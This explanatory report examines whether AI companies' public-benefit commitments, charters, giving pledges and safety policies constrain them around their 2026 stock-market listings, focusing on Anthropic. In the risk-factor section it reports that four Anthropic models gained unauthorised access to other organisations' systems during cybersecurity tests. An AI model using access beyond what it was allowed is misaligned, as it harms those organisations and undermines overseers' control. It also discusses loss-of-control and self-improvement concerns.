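# Public-benefit commitments made before a stock-market listing: how they work and whether they constrain AI companies

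## What a commitment is and what a stock-market listing changes

A public-benefit commitment is a company's promise to serve people other than its shareholders, such as customers, neighbours or humanity as a whole. The promise can be anything from a motto on a website to a clause in the company's founding documents. Such promises become harder to rely on when a company first sells shares to the general public, in an initial public offering (IPO). After an IPO the shares trade on a stock exchange, and most buyers hope to make money.

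Three large companies with AI businesses went public or filed to do so in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June at $135 a share, according to Geo News' *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed on 8 June. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The banks running the sale bought extra shares, which brought the amount raised to $93.5 billion, and a private sale to business partners brought it to $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

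OpenAI is still private. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, called the autumn an "ill-advised moment to go public". On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors. It wanted more in September, but investor interest fell short.

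### The basic corporate terms

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, usually with a claim on the company's profits and a vote on some of its decisions. A company comes into existence by filing a charter, or certificate of incorporation, with a US state, very often Delaware. The charter sets the company's purpose, voting rules and share classes, which are kinds of share with different rights.

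Share classes let a company separate voting power from claims on profits, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, carry the same claim on profits but almost no votes. Class F and Class T each consist of a single share with votes but no claim on profits. The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of general votes, and the Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect some of the directors.

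A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care (to inform themselves before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests before their own). These duties don't require directors to make as much money as possible, though people often think they do. Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed and honest business decision, so the board of an ordinary company can spend heavily on safety if it can connect the spending to the company's long-run value.

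Directors have less freedom to put other interests ahead of shareholders' money when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' money against other interests, so their boards would have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

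In its prospectus (Form S-1), a US company describes its business, risks and governance to possible buyers of its shares. It can first submit a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. This step is not binding, and Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic could still back out after it. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed enough but does not vouch for its promises. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

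### What a listing changes

Once a company lists its shares, it largely loses the ability to choose its investors. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Index funds can also become shareholders soon after a listing, because Nasdaq cut the wait before a new stock can join its index from three months to 15 days, the Miami Herald reported. These funds buy the stocks in an index regardless of each company's mission.

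Still, a listing does not always give new owners control. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the IPO covered only about 8.4% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares. The buyers got about 15% of the Class A shares, and Class A as a whole carries 49.9% of general votes, so the buyers hold roughly 7% of those votes. They cannot outvote the founders, though they can complain, sell or sue.

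Disclosure changes more, because a listed company must publish quarterly and annual accounts, report major events promptly and reveal what it pays its top executives. Gadinis told Ortutay that this openness could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. That seems plausible for finances and scandals but less so for safety, because disclosure law centres on what a reasonable investor would consider important. If a company weakens a safety test with no foreseeable effect on its profits, it may have no duty to tell anyone.

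A listed company must also follow the exchange's rules, including one that requires most directors to be independent of management. Nasdaq waives this rule for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic counts as one.

More people can sue after a listing. Buyers of the shares can claim damages if the prospectus contained an important false statement, and they need not prove that the company meant to mislead them. For most later false statements, they must prove intent or recklessness. Shareholders of both private and listed companies can sue directors on the company's behalf for breach of duty.

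These lawsuits are poorly suited to enforcing public-benefit promises, though. Courts tend to dismiss lofty language as "puffery", meaning talk too vague for an investor to rely on. Investors who sue over a false statement must also show a loss, so they have no claim if the company breaks its promise and its share price rises. The listing gives the people the promise was meant to protect no right to sue unless they own shares.

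Finally, staff and founders can turn their shares into cash. In a private company they usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. In an IPO some holders can sell straight away, but most other insiders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Anthropic's existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in its IPO, worth about $2 billion. SpaceX's existing holders sold none in its IPO, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

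Anthropic's lock-up on share sales ends in stages. According to MarketWatch, staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February free about 1.3 billion shares, and another 1.7 billion are released after the company's annual results. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. An Anthropic researcher who argues for delaying a model can now check the company's share price and the value of her own shares every day.

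OpenAI gave a related reason for taking its time. In a June statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), it mentioned "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" but did not name them.

### Six kinds of promise

A company can make the same promise in forms that vary widely in strength. The forms differ in who can enforce the promise, who can change it, what happens if the company breaks it, and who would know if it did. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest.

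| Kind of promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What follows a breach | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nobody, unless it misled investors or customers | Management, at any time | Criticism and lost trust | Anyone, if the words are precise enough to check |
| Company policy | Management and the board, or a regulator where a law makes the policy binding | Management or the board | Embarrassment, sometimes a penalty | Mostly staff |
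| Contract | The other party | Both parties together | Damages or a court order | The other party, if it can inspect |
| Charter provision | Shareholders, through a court | The board and shareholders, by a set vote | A court can block or undo the decision | Directors, and shareholders who obtain records |
| Right to choose directors | The holder of the right, without a court | Whoever can amend the document that grants it | New directors | The holder, if directors keep it informed |
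| Undertaking to a regulator | A public authority | The authority and the company together | A lawsuit, a penalty or a lost permission | The authority, if it demands reports |

Google's "Don't Be Evil" is the classic public statement. The company featured the motto in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it. Vague wording protects a company as much as the lack of legal force does. For example, Anthropic describes itself on its page for IPO investors as "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks", meaning those of AI, and it is hard to think of a single event that would prove this false.

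A company policy can be far more exact. For example, a company might publish a rule that it will run certain tests before it releases a model, and outsiders can then at least ask whether it ran them. But the company can usually rewrite the rule, and it often judges its own compliance.

A contract gives someone besides the promise-maker a say, but only someone with a stake of their own. In a lock-up, for example, insiders promise the banks that they will not sell their shares, and the banks can usually release them early. Members of the public who bought shares while counting on the lock-up have no say. A promise to humanity made by contract has the same weakness, because humanity did not sign it and the party that did may have other priorities.

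To change its charter, a Delaware company normally needs a proposal from its board and a majority of all the votes that shareholders could cast. The charter can require a supermajority, such as two thirds, for changes to particular clauses. A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes can approve a change alone under an ordinary majority, but needs other shareholders' votes to reach two thirds.

The holder of the right to choose directors can replace those whose judgement it no longer trusts, without going to court or proving that anyone broke a promise. However, Gadinis pointed out that Anthropic's Trust cannot make the company's everyday decisions, and would have to go to the effort of removing directors if it disagreed with them. The founders and employees, acting together, may also be able to overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its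 S-1*.

An undertaking to a regulator puts enforcement in the hands of an official who owns no shares and does not work for the company. OpenAI has given such undertakings to two state attorneys general. Enforcement may still weaken if the official loses interest or is voted out.

This order is a rule of thumb, and a precise contract can easily be stronger than a vague charter clause. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also ranked the forms differently, calling Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal" than the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. As a legal tool, the Foundation's power looks stronger, because the Foundation can change the board without having to persuade a court. Axios' ranking makes more sense if one expects the Foundation never to use that power.

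### When a promise constrains a company

A promise constrains a company if it leads the company to give up money, time or political favour that it would otherwise have kept. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit gets expensive. If a company keeps a promise while doing so requires no sacrifice, that is weak evidence that the promise constrains it.

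The main difficulty is showing what a company "would not otherwise have done." A company might delay a model by three months and cite its charter, when the actual reason was that the model was not ready, its lawyers feared a lawsuit, or a large customer had threatened to leave. The delay would be costly in each case, but the charter would not have caused it.

There is also a selection problem, because companies that already meant to behave well may be the ones that make promises. Suppose eight of ten companies that adopt a public-benefit charter behave well, compared with three of ten companies without one. If the same eight would have behaved well anyway, the charters changed nothing, and the difference between the groups only reflects what their founders already intended.

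Comparing a company's conduct before and after it became a public benefit corporation (PBC) helps a little. For example, Veeva Systems, a software company, listed in 2013 with a conventional structure and became a PBC in 2021. But Veeva chose when to convert, and whatever led it to convert may also have changed its conduct. There are also few listed PBCs, and Ortutay notes that they are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

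Better evidence comes from cases where the people running a company wanted to break a promise and somebody stopped them, or where they kept it under protest. A change of leadership can also help, because the new leaders did not make the promise themselves. Anthropic may not provide such evidence for a long time. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely through their Class F share, and while they do, outsiders will struggle to tell whether good behaviour comes from the structure or from the founders.

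A promise can constrain a company without leaving any public trace, because managers who expect trustees or a regulator to block a plan may never propose it. The absence of public disputes is therefore weak evidence either way, unless board minutes or court documents show what managers considered and dropped.

A promise that constrains no one can also be informative if it was expensive to make. Axios suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares. If so, the founders gave up money to keep it, which is some evidence of their intentions. The shares sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). So the status did not scare buyers away, though nobody can know what they would have paid without it.

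## Mission statements and giving pledges made before a listing

A mission statement is easy to write, and a company about to list has good reasons to write one, because customers, staff and some investors like them. Founders sometimes also promise to give away part of their shares. Neither kind of promise lets outsiders run the company, but the wording can matter in court, and the pledges can be large. At Anthropic, the pledged shares are worth more than $100 billion.

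### How a mission statement travels through a prospectus

Some founders open a prospectus with a signed letter to future shareholders, explaining how they mean to run the company. Google's 2004 letter is the best known. The company's lawyers also include the mission in the description of the business and in the risk factors, a long list of things that could make the shares lose value.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's mission as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company's 2021 charter had referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). The cover also states that directors must balance this purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, but it gives no measure of benefit and does not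 rank the three considerations. Experts told Ortutay that this leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to judge its own success.

The risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), compared with 50,400 for the next longest of the technology filings Mills examined and 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

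Some of the warnings are about how a company's principles could hurt its business. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the resulting dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers may delay or drop purchases. Other public benefit corporations have warned more generally that their public-benefit purpose might hurt their financial results, as the insurer Lemonade did in its 2020 prospectus.

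Such warnings protect a company from investors who object to lost profit. Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for six months on safety grounds and loses $10 billion in sales. If a shareholder sues, Anthropic's lawyers can point to the cover page, where the company warned investors before they bought shares that directors would weigh more than money.

Suppose Anthropic releases the model on time and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. A critic who says this was not "responsible development" has to explain what responsible development requires. Anthropic can answer that it weighed the danger against the good the model would do, or against the danger of a less careful rival releasing a similar model first, so the mission statement is compatible with both decisions.

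Readers of the filing disagree about its candour. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had told non-investors very little, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The word count is weak evidence of candour because lawyers add risk factors mainly to prevent lawsuits.

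Anthropic has also long argued that its mission and its profits mostly go together. It wrote in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that for most day-to-day decisions public benefit "is not at odds with commercial success or stockholder returns". That is probably true, but it doesn't show how the company would decide in the rare cases where the two conflict.

### When the words create liability

US securities law is strictest about the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if, on the day it took effect, the document misstated an important fact or left out one needed to stop it from misleading. The issuing company is strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defence. Directors and banks can escape liability if they show they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic says its registration statement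 took effect on 18 November 2026.

Damages under section 11 are limited to the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower, minus the price at which the buyer sold or the shares' value when the suit began. The company can subtract any part of the fall that it proves was caused by something other than the misleading statement. Somebody who bought Anthropic shares at the opening price of $111.50 and sold at the next day's close of $88.30 lost $23.20 a share but has no damages under section 11, because $88.30 is above the offering price of $83.

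Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). People who bought on the exchange may be unable to do this, because Anthropic's staff could sell existing shares from the first day.

Most claims based on mission language fail at an earlier step, because courts treat such language as puffery. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking it. The judges called the code aspirational because it described how people at the company ought to behave and did not state that they all did. The shareholders had sued under a different securities rule, but courts apply a similar test for whether a fact is important under section 11.

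Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a company that writes "we believe" can still be liable if it did not hold the belief, or if it left out facts about the belief's basis that a reasonable investor would need.

Warnings can also mislead investors. In 2021 the same appeals court revived a suit by shareholders who said Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned only that security problems might occur when it already knew of one in its Google+ social network. That ruling may help explain why Anthropic disclosed break-ins that had already happened.

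In its filing, quoted by Ortutay, Anthropic says, "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" in which AI may have decisive influence over human affairs. The only factual claim here is that the company is striving. "Safely" has no defined threshold, and "help" implies that the outcome also depends on others, so a court would very likely call the sentence puffery. To prove the claim false, a shareholder would need something like a memo from before 18 November in which the board told managers to ignore safety, and would still have to show a loss.

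Anthropic's account of the break-ins is different because a court could check it against the company's own records. According to Mills, the company wrote that it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. If staff had such evidence when the filing took effect, that statement was false. Dry statements like this, deep in the risk factors, often have the most legal force.

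Consumer-protection claims do not require a fall in the share price. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive customers. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property, though they can win only an injunction or their money back.

These laws can apply to a company's claims about its own good conduct. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against Nike over its public defence of working conditions at its suppliers, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. But Nike's claims were about factory wages and safety, which someone could check.

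Florida's attorney general brought a claim of this type against OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). It is much easier to test whether a chatbot gives children advice on harming themselves than whether it benefits humanity.

Altman's broader promises would be harder to use in court. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing, he published a post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Section 11 will not apply to those statements unless OpenAI repeats them in its registration statement.

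### The Public Citizen suit

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, four nonprofits, including the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

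*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, treats the companies' warnings as true. After listing what company leaders have said about catastrophe, the nonprofits write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

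They also quote Anthropic's prospectus, which the company had amended two days earlier. In its risk factors, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It included the warning to protect itself against shareholders' claims, but people who own no shares now cite it to argue that the company should stop. A company can't easily avoid this, because omitting the warning would expose it to claims from investors.

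The nonprofits' legal theory does not depend on any broken promise. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
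- deploying models that their developers may lose control of

The first of these is awkward for Anthropic. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

To sue, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. They argue that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the companies' models, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Winning will be harder, because they are asking one state judge to halt much of an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate, partly over harms that have not yet happened. No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November.

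In a September lawsuit, subscribers' lawyers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A mission statement is little help against this claim or the public nuisance claim, because a company's promises don't exempt it from the law.

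### Google's promises, 2004 to 2025

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, put a letter at the front of the company's 2004 prospectus. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they warned that Google might "forgo some short term gains" to do good things for the world, but wrote that shareholders would do better in the long term with such a company.

Google also made a more exact promise in the letter, saying it intended to give a foundation about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form", along with some of its employees' time. In 2005 it set the equity portion at 3 million shares over 20 years and gave the Google Foundation $90 million. Its annual report for that year said it did not expect to give the foundation more in the foreseeable future. Much of the work went instead to Google.org, a unit inside the company that could invest in start-ups and lobby more freely than a charity.

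Google continued to give, and in 2017 it promised $1 billion in grants over five years. That was $200 million a year, when 1% of its parent's annual profit was about $127 million. It is much harder to establish what happened to the shares. Two later stock splits would have turned 3 million shares into 120 million, worth $12 billion even at $100 each, well below their price in 2025. The foundation would have received that growth if Google had handed over the shares early, but with yearly grants the company kept it and could decide each year what to give.

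Alphabet's 2015 code of conduct used "do the right thing" rather than Google's motto, "Don't be evil". In 2018 Google removed the motto from the opening of its own code but kept it in the last line.

That same year thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

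Google deleted the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, defended the new version in a blog post, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Shareholders had no vote on the change, and the employees who had pressed for the principles had no legal way to stop it.

Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years. Because the pledge was precise, Google had to remove it publicly to stop being bound by it, and reporters noticed at once. A company never has to repeal a vague commitment like "Don't be evil", because it can always claim that its actions are not evil.

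### Companies that signed the Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large US companies. They committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Researchers have since checked whether the signatories' companies behaved differently from other firms, and whether they changed anything after the signing.

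*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* by accounting scholars Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compares listed signatories with similar firms in the same industries. The signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. This reverses the selection problem, since companies with worse records seem to have been keener to sign.

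One reply is that much of this conduct came before the statement, so the comparison shows what kind of company signed rather than the effect of signing. Signatories are also very large, and a company with more factories has more chances to break a rule. Comparing signatories with firms of similar size reduces that problem but may not remove it.

For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School asked 173 signatories who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said that its board had. Chief executives normally take a major change of direction to the board, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that they had not regarded signing as a major change. The finding is weaker because the other 125 companies did not answer, though a company whose board had approved the statement would have had little reason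 to hide it.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined the governance documents of more than 130 listed signatories. Most companies that had updated their guidelines had not raised the standing of employees or communities. Directors' pay was still closely tied to the share price. When shareholders asked companies how they would carry out the statement, most replied that it required no changes.

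Supporters of the statement say the companies were already looking after these groups, so they had nothing to rewrite. That would explain the unchanged documents just as well, but it fits poorly with the record of violations. Colin Mayer of Oxford University objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita had set up a false choice between shareholders and everyone else, and argued for making a company's purpose binding on the people who run it.

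On either side's account, signing the statement changed little. The signatories had added nothing to their charters and given nobody new powers, so the studies are good evidence about statements alone but much weaker evidence about structures like Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's giving pledges

A giving pledge concerns who eventually gets the money, not how the company behaves, so a company could keep its pledge in full while building dangerous products. The pledge might still affect behaviour indirectly, since founders who expect to give away most of their shares have less to gain personally from a higher share price.

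Anthropic announced its pledge in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), eight days before it published its prospectus. Subject to stockholder approval, it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI.

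The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", according to the prospectus wording quoted in Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). The pledge does not cover their other assets, although news reports often describe it as 80% of their wealth. Many employees have pledged shares too, and the company matches their gifts. Anthropic says all these pledges total roughly 20% of its shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

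The value of 5% depends on which shares one counts. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares after the IPO, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gives the more widely reported figure of $1.5 trillion. That figure is fully diluted, which means it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026).

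| Pledge | Number of shares | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | 670 million to 900 million | $56 billion to $75 billion |
| Founders, 80% of about 1.69 billion shares | 1.35 billion | $112 billion |
| All pledges, about 20% of the company | 2.7 billion to 3.6 billion | $222 billion to $300 billion |

Sataua valued the fund at about $50 billion using the last private share price, roughly $59. The same shares would be worth about $71 billion at $83, towards the upper end of the range. Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the value of the founders' pledge.

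The fund's growth formula can be read in two ways, though under either reading the board may add nothing. Suppose the company's value triples from the baseline. If each step is 50% of the baseline, the company has completed four steps, and the fund could grow to 13% of the company. If each step is 50% on top of the last one, the company has completed only two, and the fund could grow to 9%.

The fund's legal form matters more than the formula. Anthropic set it up as a limited liability company that it owns outright, and said this would let it switch between forms of giving. If it had given the shares to an independent charity, the law would have required that they be used for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general could have sued over misuse. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a charity and holds its own stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's board controls both the company and the fund,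 so it could slow or redirect the giving. Other shareholders also give up little until the fund sells its shares or gives them away.

Anthropic has said the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Nobody outside the company has an obvious right to enforce that promise or the rest of the pledge. A shareholder could try to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, but few shareholders would go to court to make their company give more away. The workers and nonprofits who might receive the money have no claim to it.

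The founders' pledge is even weaker legally. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients undecided. A charity can sometimes enforce a donor's promise, especially if it has spent money relying on that promise, but no charity can do so until a founder names it as a recipient. A securities claim would also be very difficult, because Anthropic told buyers that the founders might change their minds.

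The founders could keep the pledge without losing control. According to Sataua, a founder who keeps just 2% of the Class A shares they owned at the IPO retains a say over the controlling Class F share. After giving away 80%, the seven would still have about $4 billion each on average at the IPO price.

The listing makes part of the pledge easier to check. Directors and senior officers of a US listed company must report gifts of its shares to the SEC within two business days. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sit on the board, so the public will be able to see when they give shares away, though not always who ultimately benefits.

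## Safety policies that a company can rewrite itself

A safety policy is a company's published set of rules for what it will do as its AI models become more dangerous. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, about three months before it filed for its IPO, and dropped the best-known promise in it, which was to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough.

### How a safety policy works

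Most safety policies consist of if-then rules. If a model gains a particular dangerous ability, the company must have particular protections in place. Companies use the term "capability threshold" for the level of ability that triggers a rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test was how much more such people could do with the model than with the online resources available in 2023.

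Anthropic ran its full tests if a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, or if six months of smaller improvements had built up. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Staff tested versions without the usual safety training, because someone who stole the model or a skilled user might get around it. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

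A model that crossed the weapons threshold needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These had to stop determined users from misusing the model, and stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected the security work alone to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the tests and protections were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Trust before a release but did not need consent from either. The board had to approve any changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

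The policy did affect what Anthropic built. The company turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It has also built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and by its own assessment the policy pushed it to develop better ones (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic also tended to adjust rules it found hard to meet. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders.

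### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans whatever rivals do, and to recommend stricter measures to the whole industry |
| When Anthropic stops | It pauses training if it cannot meet the security standard, and withdraws a released model if nothing else reduces the risk enough | It delays highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it needs to catch up with rivals that all have strong safeguards |
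| Effect of rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them | Rivals' conduct decides whether the promise to delay applies |
| Theft by governments | Anthropic expects to need protection at the highest thresholds, with details to follow | Protection is a recommendation to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level remote researcher | Anthropic must meet several safety goals and publish an externally reviewed report once a model could fit two years of AI progress into one |
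| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic kept its existing protections but gave up its promise to add stronger ones before going further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In a footnote to the old promise, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the policy's first version, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic had also never defined the protections it would need at the highest thresholds, so part of the promise it withdrew was unfinished.

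Even so, the revision loosened the footnote's terms as well as making it prominent. The old text required a rival to go first, but Anthropic can now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold without the recommended protections, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals all have strong safeguards.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. The goals include doing ambitious security research and keeping central records of all its critical AI development. Anthropic calls them public goals, not "hard commitments", but it has said it will try not to weaken a goal just because it missed it.

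Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models and the riskier models that only staff use, and in it Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. That is stricter than the old rule for releases, which left the decision to two people.

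Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic largely decides whether both conditions apply.

The company revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could pause in other circumstances if it chose to, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, shows that in July the company stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive the unredacted reports, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

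### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answers

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Anthropic had also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

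Some of the protections may also have been unachievable. The research organisation RAND has described security strong enough to stop the most capable governments as "currently not possible" for a company. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

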